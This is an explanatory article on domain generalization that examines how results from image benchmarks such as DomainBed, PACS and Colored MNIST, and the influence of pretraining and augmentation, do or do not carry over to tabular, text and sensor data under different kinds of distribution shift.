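# Limits of image benchmarks for judging domain generalization methods on tabular, text and sensor data

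## Domain generalization, its image benchmarks and the kinds of distribution shift

In machine learning, domain generalization means training a model on data from several sources so that it predicts well on data from a source it has not seen. Researchers have compared methods for it mostly on image collections, but people who work with quite different data also read the results. For example, a hospital group may want to predict which patients will return within a month of discharge. It has labelled records from five hospitals and is about to take over a sixth. A staff member reads that a new method scored two points above ordinary training on a benchmark of photos, cartoons and sketches. The relevance of this result to the sixth hospital's records depends on whether that hospital differs from the other five in anything like the way a cartoon differs from a photo.

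### The formal problem

A domain is one source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a state, a device or a drawing style. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, define it as a joint distribution over inputs X and labels Y. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who introduced the DomainBed benchmark suite in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, define the task as learning a predictor f from D training domains that has low error on domain D + 1. In their setup, each training domain d = 1, …, D supplies a labelled dataset of independent draws from its own distribution P(Xᵈ, Yᵈ), and training may not use labels or inputs from domain D + 1.

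Unsupervised domain adaptation is easier because the unlabelled inputs of the new domain are available during training. If the sixth hospital could share its admission records before anyone knew which patients would be readmitted, the group could at least compare the new inputs with the old ones. Often such records can't be shared, and Duan and colleagues cite privacy rules and organizations keeping their data separate as reasons.

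A domain generalization method has no data from the test domain, so it has to assume that something stays the same across domains. The training data can't confirm that this assumption holds for an unseen domain. How much must stay the same depends on how ambitious the goal is. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) aims to minimize the largest error Rₑ(f) over all environments e that could arise, where "environment" means a domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz have a more modest goal. They train on all domains but one, measure accuracy on the held-out domain, and average over the choices of held-out domain.

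### X-shift, Y|X-shift and label shift

Any joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X),

so two domains can differ in which inputs occur, in which labels go with a given input, or in both.

An **X-shift**, or covariate shift, changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). A classifier that learned to recognize dogs from photographs faces one when it receives pencil sketches, which look different but which a person would still label as dogs. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues built a tabular example from US census records, where the task was to predict whether a Californian earns more than $50,000. They split the records at age 25, drew 80 percent of the training data from the younger group, and reversed the proportions in the test data. For text, Duan and colleagues give the example of a sentiment classifier trained on posts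 from 2022 and applied to later ones, after generative AI had changed how people write.

The sensor example is a motor that runs under new operating conditions, so that the same fault sounds different. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) diagnosed motor faults from vibration and sound. Ordinary training on three operating conditions gave 69.9 percent accuracy on the fourth, averaged over runs that held out each condition in turn. Training on the held-out condition's own data gave 99.9 percent. The 99.9 percent figure means that the signal almost completely determines the fault within each condition. That suggests an X-shift but does not prove one, since a vibration that is normal at one speed could be a symptom at another. The thirty-point gap is also a reason not to treat X-shifts as harmless. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that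 when the inputs of two domains do not overlap at all, there is no reason, without prior knowledge, to expect a predictor trained in one to work in the other.

A **Y|X-shift**, or concept shift, is a change in the distribution of labels for the same input. Liu and colleagues' main tabular example is the same income task moved from California to Puerto Rico, where a person with the same schooling and occupation has a different chance of earning more than $50,000. Duan and colleagues describe an American online retailer that wanted to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. Its training data came from customers who joined between January and September 2012, when no discount exceeded 20 percent. In October 2012 the firm launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion. Large emailed discounts were associated with a higher risk of losing the customer before the launch and a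 lower risk after it. The customers had also changed, so the case mixes both kinds of shift. A neural network's AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random departing customer above a random staying one) fell from 0.729 to 0.676.

The same thing can happen in the other kinds of data. "Unpredictable from start to finish" is praise in a review of a thriller but a complaint in a review of a car's steering. A wristband reading of 45 heartbeats a minute is normal for an endurance athlete but a reason to call a doctor for a frail patient. For images, *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020) presents evidence that chest X-ray models fail across datasets because of a shift in the labels rather than in the images. This can happen, for example, when two hospitals label the same shadow on the lung as different findings.

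**Label shift** uses the other factorization, P(Y) · P(X|Y). The proportions of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) motivates this assumption with medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of an outbreak, in which more people have the disease but it produces the same symptoms. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists other reasons prevalence changes, including the season, public health measures, demographic change and clinical practice. Examples from image, text and sensor data are a wildlife camera at a site with more deer, a mailbox that receives more spam in December, and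 a factory whose older machines break down more often.

Label shift usually causes a Y|X-shift too. Suppose 80 percent of sick people and 10 percent of healthy people have a cough. If 5 percent of the population is sick, a person with a cough is sick with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30 percent. If 20 percent is sick, that probability rises to 67 percent. The exception is when the input fully determines the label. For example, a clear photo of a deer has the label "deer" no matter how rare deer are at the site. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the covariate shift assumption also holds in this case, even if the label causes the input.

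### The image datasets

DomainBed, in its first release, brought together seven datasets, and most published comparisons use some of them.

PACS has 9,991 pictures in seven classes, and its domains are four styles: art, cartoons, photos and sketches. Office-Home has 15,588 pictures in 65 classes, divided into art, clip art, product images and real-world images. DomainNet is the largest, with 586,575 pictures in 345 classes and six styles, including infographics and quick drawings. VLCS has 10,729 photographs in five classes, and its domains are four older photo collections (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09 and VOC2007). In Terra Incognita, the domains are four places where camera traps photographed wild animals. DomainBed's version of it has 24,788 pictures in ten classes.

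The remaining two are artificial variants of MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits. Rotated MNIST turns the digits by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees, and each angle is a domain. Colored MNIST differs in that Arjovsky and colleagues designed it to have a Y|X-shift. Digits from 0 to 4 get the label 0 and digits from 5 to 9 the label 1, and then a quarter of the labels flip at random. Each image is then coloured to match its label, red for 1 and green for 0, in 80 percent of cases in one training domain, 90 percent in the other, and 10 percent in the test domain. A red seven has label 1 with probability 0.92 in the first training domain and 0.96 in the second, but only 0.25 in the test domain.

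It also differs from the other six datasets, in which, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe, the domain changes the distribution of images but probably doesn't affect which label is right for an image. A benchmark average over the seven is therefore mostly an average over X-shifts, and the shifts between photos, cartoons and sketches in the hospital group's article are all X-shifts.

### The main families of method

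**Empirical risk minimization** (ERM) is ordinary training, which pools the examples from all training domains and minimizes the average error without using domain labels. It is the baseline against which domain generalization methods are compared.

**Group distributionally robust optimization** (group DRO) gives more weight to the domains on which the model does worst. In DomainBed's implementation, each training step multiplies a domain's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the domain's loss. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that, under regularity conditions, the solution to this kind of worst-case objective is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training errors. They concluded that the objective helps with domains that lie between the training domains but does little for domains outside their range.

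**Feature alignment** starts from the way a neural network divides into a featurizer φ, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a classifier w, which turns those numbers into a label. Alignment methods train φ so that the features have the same distribution in every domain:

- CORAL matches their mean and covariance.
- MMD matches the distributions through a statistical distance, the maximum mean discrepancy.
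- DANN (domain-adversarial neural networks) trains a second network to guess the domain from the features while φ learns to defeat it.

Forcing features to look alike across domains can be a problem because, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, the real causes of the label may be more common in one domain than in another. A hospital with older and sicker patients should have a different distribution of risk, and matching the features can erase that difference.

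**Invariant risk minimization** (IRM) permits the features to be more or less common in different domains, and requires only that the same feature values go with the same labels. In symbols, it chooses φ and w to minimize the sum of the errors Rₑ(w ∘ φ) over the training domains, subject to

w ∈ argminᵥ Rₑ(v ∘ φ) for every training domain e.

The same classifier must be the best possible one in each domain separately. For squared error or cross-entropy, this means that the expected label given the features, E[Y | φ(X) = h], must be equal in all domains. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty on the gradient of each domain's error.

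In an example from the same paper, a cause X₁ produces an outcome Y with noise of variance σ², and Y produces an effect X₂ with noise of variance 1. For instance, X₁ could be the severity of an illness, Y the days a patient spends in hospital, and X₂ the bill. The best linear prediction of Y from both variables gives X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 in a domain with σ² = 10 and 0.95 in one with σ² = 20. A model trained on the pooled domains therefore gives most of the weight to the bill, and predicts badly wherever the hospital changes its prices. A prediction from X₁ alone gives it the weight 1 in both domains, and IRM should find this stable rule.

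On Colored MNIST, ERM learned the colours and had a reported test accuracy of 17.1 percent, compared with 66.9 percent for IRM and 73.0 percent for a model that saw only grey images. However, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that IRMv1 failed on some variants of the dataset, most clearly when the colour was the stable feature and the digit the unstable one.

**Mixup**, in the form DomainBed uses, blends examples from random pairs of domains. It combines inputs x and x′, with labels y and y′, into a new input λx + (1 − λ)x′ with the label λy + (1 − λ)y′, where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training on these blends discourages abrupt changes in the prediction between one domain's examples and another's.

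All of these date from before large pretrained models became the usual starting point for work on images. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025) describes a move to methods based on such foundation models for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of an image, and finds that they significantly influence performance.

### Labels that people read off the input, and outcomes that nobody can

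Arjovsky and colleagues offer an explanation for why X-shifts dominate in image data, in the imagined conversation between two students that closes their paper. In most image datasets, people chose the labels by looking at the pictures. Dataset makers often ask several people to label each picture, to bring the label as close as possible to a fixed function of the picture. If annotators everywhere follow the same habits, P(Y|X) is close to 0 or 1 for each picture and is the same in every domain. A single rule is then correct in every domain, and ordinary training (ERM) has a good chance of finding it, given enough examples from enough domains. This fits DomainBed's finding that no method beat ERM by more than a point on average.

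One of the students objects, drawing on the causality literature, that a handwritten digit is an effect of what the writer had in mind, and that P(Y|X) often varies between domains when the input is an effect of the label. The other replies that the model's task is to imitate the annotator, who sees the pixels before choosing a label. Under either account, a label that the image fully determines doesn't change between domains, so the direction of causation matters less than how much uncertainty about the label remains once the input is known.

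In a table of loans a great deal remains. Nobody can look at a row with income, age and debt and see a default in it; the default happens later, and partly for reasons that no column records. Write C for such an unrecorded cause. Then

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y | X, C = c) · P(C = c | X), summed over the values c.

Suppose that in every region, applicants with identical rows default with probability 5 percent if their job is secure and 40 percent if it is not, and that the rows don't record job security. In a region where one in ten of these applicants has an insecure job, their overall default risk is 8.5 percent. In a region where half do, it is 22.5 percent. P(Y|X) is more than twice as high in the second region, although job security affects default in the same way in both. Relapse risk can shift similarly if it depends on whether patients take their tablets at home, or have anyone there to notice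 when they stop.

Liu and colleagues give this explanation for tables, using the example of a disease whose prevalence depends on unrecorded lifestyle and socioeconomic factors. The revised version of their work, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), reports that Y|X-shifts are the most prevalent kind in its tabular data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) draws the same contrast with vision and adds that under such shifts the training data may reveal little about the new domain. The contrast also affects how one can alter the inputs. Recolouring a photo of a dog does not change its label, but *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that it is hard to alter the columns of a table and be sure that the outcome would have stayed the same.

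This also limits what a better method could achieve. Duan and colleagues count IRM among the methods that suit X-shifts, even though Colored MNIST is a Y|X-shift. In Colored MNIST, the relation between the digit's shape and the label never changes, so IRM only has to discard the colour. When an unrecorded variable causes the shift, the existing columns may contain no combination with a stable relation to the outcome for the method to find. Liu and colleagues suggest identifying the missing variable and collecting data on it.

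Text and images can each have labels that an annotator assigns from the input or labels that record a separate outcome. A sentiment label assigned by reading a review is much like the label of a photo, whereas a discharge letter paired with the patient's later readmission is much like a row of loan data. Arjovsky and colleagues' own counterexample is an X-ray labeled with the result of a biopsy on the same patient. No radiologist derived that label from the image, and the image may not contain the information needed to determine it. The hospital group's readmissions are also separate outcomes.

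## What DomainBed compared and how to read its results

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of domain generalization methods, each with its own choice of datasets, network and tuning procedure, so it was hard to tell what had caused an improvement. The best reported accuracy on PACS rose from 69.2 percent in 2017 to 84.5 percent in 2019, but the networks had changed as well. Work on PACS moved from AlexNet, an early image network, to the deeper ResNet-18 and later to ResNet-50 (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*).

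Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare methods under equal conditions. Their numbers below come from the first version of their paper, dated July 2020. The suite now includes more algorithms.

### The protocol

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested nine algorithms on the seven datasets, holding out each of the 31 domains in turn. Besides ERM and the six other methods introduced above, they tested C-DANN, a variant of DANN that matches features separately within each class, and MLDG, which uses meta-learning to train a model that adapts quickly from one training domain to another.

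Every algorithm has hyperparameters, settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate or the strength of IRM's penalty. For each algorithm and held-out domain, the study drew 20 random combinations and trained a network with each. It ran this whole procedure three times, with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits each time. Many earlier papers repeated only the last step, training with the chosen hyperparameters, so their error bars left out the variation from the search. Holding out 31 domains for nine algorithms, with 20 combinations and three repetitions, takes 16,740 networks. The total was 45,900 because one of the rules for choosing a model requires extra networks trained with two domains held out.

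For the five datasets of photographs and drawings, the study started with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and augmented the images with crops, flips and colour changes. For the two MNIST datasets, it trained a small network from scratch without augmentation.

### Three rules for choosing a model

Machine learning researchers usually choose hyperparameters by measuring accuracy on held-out data that resemble the test data. In domain generalization no such data exist, and many papers did not report how they chose theirs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem that requires an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains. They consider a method without a selection rule incomplete, and they ran their comparison under three such rules.

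*Training-domain validation* sets aside part of each training domain, pools these parts, and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. This assumes that test and training examples have similar distributions. The hospital group would choose the model that best predicts readmission for held-out patients from its five current hospitals.

*Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* simulates the arrival of a new domain. For each combination of hyperparameters, it leaves out each training domain in turn, trains a model on the others, and measures accuracy on the one left out. It then trains a final model on all the training domains, using the combination with the best average accuracy. With five training hospitals, each combination would take five models, each trained on four hospitals. The assumption is that the known domains and the new one come from the same population of domains,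 and five hospitals are a small sample for judging that population.

The *test-domain oracle* chooses the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark, since the test domain is supposed to be unknown. They included it for methods that have no well-justified selection rule yet, and asked researchers to label such results clearly. They also allowed only one evaluation on the test domain per combination of hyperparameters, at the end of training.

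### Averages over the seven datasets

The table gives the average accuracy in percent over all seven datasets.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
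| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

Under training-domain validation, the best method is 0.2 points ahead of ERM. The largest lead under any rule is MMD's 0.9 points with leave-one-domain-out.

The methods differ more on individual datasets, but a method that gains on one tends to lose on another. Under training-domain validation, Mixup scores 1.5 points higher than ERM on Office-Home and 1.6 points lower on DomainNet. DANN scores 1.3 points higher than ERM on VLCS and 2.1 points lower on Office-Home. Some losses are large. Group DRO scores 33.7 percent on DomainNet, compared with 41.2 percent for ERM.

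The model selection rule often matters more than the method. On PACS, ERM scores 83.3 percent with leave-one-domain-out, 85.7 with training-domain validation and 87.1 with the oracle. The article that the hospital group's staff member read reported a gain of two points on photos, cartoons and sketches, which is less than the 3.8-point difference between ERM's highest and lowest scores. If the new method used the oracle and ERM did not, the difference in rules may account for the whole gain. Random variation can also be this large. When sketches were the held-out domain, DANN's accuracy of 75.2 percent had a standard error of 2.8 points.

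ERM also beat the best previously published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. On Office-Home, for example, it scored 67.5 percent, compared with the previous best of 65.5. They suspected the gains came from the larger network, strong augmentation, careful tuning and, for Rotated MNIST, more training data. All of these are standard ways to raise in-distribution accuracy, so the result fits the pattern known as accuracy on the line. They added that their result doesn't refute the earlier work, because some of the older methods might beat ERM with the same improvements.

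The near-tie applies to nine methods in 2020, and some later methods have larger leads over ERM. In a comparison by Yu and colleagues on five image datasets, SWAD, which averages a network's weights over a stretch of its training, scored 72.9 percent and ERM scored 69.6 percent.

### The exception on Colored MNIST

On Colored MNIST, the one dataset where the relationship between inputs and labels changes across domains (a Y|X-shift), IRM averaged 70.2 percent accuracy and ERM 58.5 percent when models were selected using test-domain data (the oracle). When models were selected using validation data from the training domains, IRM averaged 51.8 percent and ERM 52.0 percent.

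The results for the separate domains show why. Colour matches the label in 90, 80 and 10 percent of cases in the three domains, while the digit's shape matches it in 75 percent of cases in all three. When the first or second domain is used for testing, the training data include the third, and colour matches the label in only about half of the pooled examples. ERM then gains nothing by relying on colour, and under training-domain validation all nine methods score between 71 and 74 percent. When the third domain is used for testing, colour matches the label in about 85 percent of the training examples. All nine methods then score between 10.0 and 10.5 percent, which is what a classifier would score using only colour.

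The selection rule contributes to this failure. On validation data from the training domains, a classifier that uses colour is right about 85 percent of the time and one that uses shape is right 75 percent of the time, so training-domain validation selects the model that will fail. Some of IRM's hyperparameter combinations produced a model that used shape. With oracle selection, IRM reached 65.2 percent on the third domain and ERM reached 30.0 percent.

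Leave-one-domain-out selection didn't find those settings either, and IRM averaged 36.3 percent accuracy under it. With only three domains, holding out one for testing and one for validation leaves one for training. IRM's requirement that the same classifier be best in every training domain then adds no constraint. This selection rule would probably work better on a dataset with more domains.

The overall average hides almost all of this. IRM leads ERM by 35 points in one domain, but by 12 points on Colored MNIST as a whole and 0.3 points over the seven datasets, because it trails ERM by an average of 1.8 points on the other six.

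The seven-dataset average is therefore a poor guide for someone whose data have a Y|X-shift. Colored MNIST supports the narrower claim that IRM can find a feature with a stable relation to the label, provided that the training domains differ in how the other features relate to the label and IRM's penalty has the right strength. But finding the right strength required labelled examples from the test domain. If the hospital group had labelled records from the sixth hospital, it could add them to its training data. Without them, it would have to choose between methods by their accuracy on the five known hospitals, and on Colored MNIST the wrong model scored higher in that kind of comparison.

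Colored MNIST is an extreme case because the relationship between colour and label reverses in the test domain. If colour still matched the label in 70 percent of cases there, a colour classifier would be only five points less accurate than a shape classifier. A Y|X-shift in real records could be closer to this milder case, and ERM would then do much less harm than the 10 percent figure suggests.

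### What the pretrained network contributes

On the other five datasets, the score also depends on the network's pretraining on ImageNet. For example, photos are not really a held-out domain when a network is trained on the art, cartoons and sketches in PACS and tested on its photos, because ImageNet consists almost entirely of photos.

Yu and colleagues tested how much ImageNet pretraining contributes to accuracy by comparing two ways of training. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network to the training domains, while linear probing adjusts only the last layer and keeps the features learned from ImageNet. If accuracy came mainly from the training domains, fine-tuning should do clearly better. On Office-Home, linear probing scored 67.9 percent and fine-tuning 65.5 percent. On the photos in PACS, linear probing scored 97.7 percent and fine-tuning 97.4 percent, but on the sketches linear probing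 scored only 45.9 percent and fine-tuning 77.1 percent. In most cases, the more a test domain resembled ImageNet, the better linear probing did relative to fine-tuning.

Yu and colleagues call this leakage of test information. That term may be too strong, since the test images themselves need not be in ImageNet. They also cite a theoretical result that fine-tuning can distort features that were already good. Both explanations imply that the features were good before training on the domains began.

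Their first recommendation is to train from scratch or start from a self-supervised network, meaning one pretrained on images without labels. Most of the usual datasets are too small for training from scratch. With one self-supervised network, MoCo-v2, fine-tuning beat linear probing on Office-Home by 57.3 to 43.4 percent, which suggests that performance now depended more on the training domains. The ranking of ten methods also changed. Fishr, which seeks invariance across domains, fell from third place to eighth, and RSC, which is related to dropout, rose from seventh to second. SWAD stayed first and ERM sixth. These changes are less dramatic than they look, because only 1.4 points separate fourth place from tenth in the new ranking. They are stronger evidence that the old ranking was fragile than that the new one is correct.

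The second recommendation is to test each trained model on several domains. DomainBed allows different hyperparameters for each test domain, so a researcher who tunes with some knowledge of the test data can fit each domain separately. In one experiment by Yu and colleagues on DomainNet, selecting models with the oracle instead of training-domain validation added 0.82 points of accuracy when each test domain could have its own model, but 0.53 when the same model had to be used for three. In another on NICO++, which contains photographs grouped by background or conditions, such as grass, water or dim light, the gain fell from 0.49 to 0.10 points. Testing one model on several domains is also closer to practice, since a hospital group that expands would probably use the same model at its seventh hospital as at its sixth.

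Switching to a newer pretrained network can raise accuracy as much as a new method does. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) used four of the DomainBed datasets. ERM averaged 59.8 percent with ResNet-50 and 61.9 with DeiT-S/16, a small vision transformer. The best of the four other methods listed with ResNet-50 also scored 61.9. The paper's own method reached 66.2 percent with DeiT-S/16. The fair estimate of its advantage is 4.3 points, measured against ERM with the same network. The 6.4-point gap over ERM with ResNet-50 also includes the gain from changing the network.

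### Web-scale pretraining and the meaning of "unseen"

Many recent methods start from CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, using hundreds of millions of pairs from the web. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the closest text. Its training data include drawings, clip art and paintings, so it is unclear in what sense the domains of PACS or DomainNet are unseen.

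Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, used this matching to divide the test images. They scored each image in five DomainBed datasets by the cosine similarity between the pretrained model's representations of the image and of the text for its correct class. They removed images scoring below 0.15, because too many had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, because many contained the class name in writing. They split the rest at 0.21, roughly where accuracy began to rise, and compared methods on the two parts. The table gives some of their average accuracies in percent.

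| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model without further training | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| MIRO + MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| Training that includes the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

CLIPood and MIRO keep the model close to its pretrained state during fine-tuning, and MPA averages weights during training. ERM, which is ordinary fine-tuning on the training domains, ends up six points below the pretrained model. On these datasets, it lost more useful knowledge than it added, and part of the newer methods' lead over ERM comes from avoiding this loss.

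CLIPood's accuracy is 27.6 points lower on the poorly aligned images than on the well-aligned ones. Some of the poorly aligned images are harder, for example because the object is small, and even a model trained on the test domain loses 15.2 points. CLIPood trails that model by 6.3 points on the well-aligned images and 18.7 on the poorly aligned ones. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretraining instead of learning new features that generalize. Their results also support a milder view, because the best methods beat ERM by about ten points on the poorly aligned images too.

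This evidence is correlational. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment that changed CLIP's training data. Earlier work had removed near-copies of test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well, but millions of other sketches and paintings remained. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell natural photographs from renditions such as drawings and paintings, and applied it to LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. At least 7.9 percent of the roughly 200 million images were renditions. They then trained one CLIP model from scratch on 57 million natural photographs and another on a random sample of the same size.

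Both models did about equally well on photographs, with 39.7 percent for the first and 37.0 for the second. On renditions, the model that had seen only photographs scored 17.8 percent and the other 39.6. When the researchers replaced 13 million of the photographs with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8 percent. The rendition test sets included five of the six DomainNet domains, with misplaced images removed. So more than half of CLIP's accuracy on these drawings and paintings depended on having seen others like them. The experiment covers only this type of shift, but the ratio between the two models hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, which makes it less likely that a larger training set alone would close the gap.

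Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, similarly judged the standard benchmarks too easy for CLIP, possibly because of contamination. By their measure, the domains within each benchmark lie close together, and CLIP classifies these datasets well without further training. They then made CLIP partly forget DomainNet, fine-tuned it on ImageNet, and tested it on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions. Its score fell from 52.7 percent before fine-tuning to 33.2 percent after fine-tuning with MIRO and 45.8 percent with CLIPood. The forgetting also reduced CLIP's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 54.2 to 48.8 percent, so the altered model is only a rough substitute for one that never saw images like DomainNet's. Still, methods that work by staying close to a pretrained model did badly once that model retained less information about the test domain.

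### The result without a pretrained model

CLIPood and MIRO preserve what a pretrained model has learned, so they have nothing to preserve when no existing model has learned from similar data. This could happen with a table whose columns only one group of hospitals records, or with readings from a new kind of sensor. In DomainBed, only the two MNIST datasets involved training from scratch. Under training-domain validation, all nine methods score almost the same on each, between 97.9 and 98.1 percent on Rotated MNIST and between 51.5 and 52.0 percent on Colored MNIST.

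Yu and colleagues also trained their ten methods from scratch on DomainNet and NICO++, the only two of their datasets that were large enough. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.261 with the usual one, which uses ImageNet pretraining, and of 0.576 and 0.600 with rankings based on two self-supervised networks. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. These figures are rough because they compare only ten methods. But if the usual ranking is such a weak guide to the order of methods on images without pretraining, there is little reason to expect it to hold for tabular data.

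The evidence for averaging weights is somewhat stronger. SWAD came first in all of these rankings, including the one without pretraining, and nothing in the technique is specific to images. In the comparison by Teterwak and colleagues, MPA alone raised accuracy on the poorly aligned images by six points over ERM. These results make weight averaging worth trying on other data, but they all come from images and don't show that it will help elsewhere.

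Terra Incognita may be the most relevant of the five real datasets for someone without a suitable pretrained model, because pretraining helps least there. CLIP scored 33.2 percent on it without further training, and CLIPood, the best generalization method, scored 58.5 percent. The same photographs are easy to classify with training data from the test location. A model trained with such data scored 92.4 percent, 34 points above CLIPood. Results on the dataset also fluctuated so much that Yu and colleagues left it out of their new rankings, so a lead of a few points on it means little.

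The reliance on pretraining is less of a flaw for someone classifying photographs, who would start from a pretrained model anyway and care more about the final accuracy than its source. DomainBed's main practical lesson, that a new method should be compared with a baseline given the same network, data and tuning effort, also applies beyond images. Before 2020, many methods had not been compared this way, and their apparent advantage disappeared once they were.

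Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote that it had proved hard to improve substantially on ERM "on these datasets", and that the success of any method depends on the problem. They also asked whether these were the right datasets. They pointed out that someone who needed to classify cartoons would collect and label a few. They suggested medical imaging in different hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities as more realistic tasks.

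## What image augmentation contributes, and what replaces it in other data

In DomainBed, every method trained on augmented images, so the near-tie between the methods doesn't show how much of their accuracy came from augmentation. These augmentations can't be applied to data such as patient records, which have no hue to change or edges to crop. If augmentation accounts for much of the accuracy on images, that part carries over to other data only where some other alteration has the same effect.

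### How altering an image removes a feature

On the five datasets of photographs and drawings, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cropped each training image to a random size and shape, resized it to 224 × 224 pixels, flipped some images left to right, varied the colours, and converted one image in ten to greyscale. They did not augment the two MNIST datasets because a researcher knows in advance which features will generalize there, and rotating the training digits of Rotated MNIST would recreate the held-out domain.

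Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think of augmentation as feature removal. A network that sees the same dog in brown, blue and green, labelled "dog" each time, learns that colour doesn't help to predict the label. They write that, with some luck, the removed features are the ones whose relation to the label changes between domains, in which case accuracy on a new domain should rise.

A small example shows how the benefit of augmentation depends on luck. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the shape in a picture matches the label 75 percent of the time in every domain. Colour matches it 90 percent of the time in the training domains and 10 percent of the time in the test domain, and the two features err independently. When they disagree in training, colour is right three times as often as shape (0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 of all pictures, against 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075). A classifier that minimizes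 training error therefore always follows colour, and scores 90 percent in training and 10 percent at test. If the researcher recolours every training picture at random, the classifier can learn only from shape, and scores 75 percent in both. But if colour had stayed 90 percent reliable in the test domain, the same recolouring would have lowered test accuracy from 90 to 75 percent.

So augmentation must alter a feature whose relation to the label varies between domains, and the label must still be true afterward. Coloring a dog blue doesn't affect the label "dog", but coloring a ripe tomato green makes the label "ripe" wrong.

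The kind of alteration matters too. Random recolouring works in this example because it makes colour misleading as often as it is right. Turning one picture in ten grey would not help, because the classifier could use shape on the grey pictures and keep using colour on the rest.

### Choosing which features to alter

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, ran nearly the same example on Colored MNIST. Training accuracy fell from 87.4 to 72.1 percent with random hue changes and small position shifts, but test accuracy rose from ERM's 17.1 percent to 74.1 percent, close to the 75 percent achievable from shape alone.

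They explain this with a causal model. The domain causes some features of an image, such as the colours of a landscape, and the class causes others, such as the outline of a cow. A common cause, such as the country where someone took the photograph, makes cows appear mostly in green pastures. The direct remedy would be to move some cows to a desert and photograph them there. Augmentation can replace this experiment if it satisfies

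aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y),

where h_d stands for the features that the domain causes, h_y for those that the class causes, f for the process that turns them into an image, and do(h_d) for changing the domain's features from outside. In words, altering the finished image must give the same result as altering the scene before taking the photograph.

Ilse and colleagues chose alterations from a list of ten, including hue, rotation and flips. For each, they trained a classifier to predict the domain from the altered images, and they kept the alterations that made its predictions least accurate. This needs only the training domains, unlike tuning IRM's penalty. But the procedure can only select alterations that someone has already put on the list, as hue was here.

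Using all ten alterations at once instead of only the selected ones lowered accuracy from 95.9 to 70.5 percent on Rotated MNIST, from 74.1 to 65.4 on Colored MNIST and from 74.9 to 58.8 on PACS. Random rotation alone caused a large drop on PACS, even though it leaves the labels correct. Animals and people stand upright in most pictures, and rotation removes this useful regularity.

Even a feature that differs between domains may be worth keeping. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) studied photographs from wildlife cameras, each with its own background. The number of trees in a background doesn't help identify species at new cameras, but the type of habitat, such as savanna or rainforest, does. Wild elephants, for example, don't live in Guatemala. The researchers cut out the animals and pasted them onto other backgrounds. On unseen cameras,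 macro F1, which weights all species equally, was 30.2 percent without augmentation and 34.7 percent with backgrounds from any camera. It was 36.5 percent with backgrounds only from cameras that had also photographed the same species, which roughly preserved the habitat.

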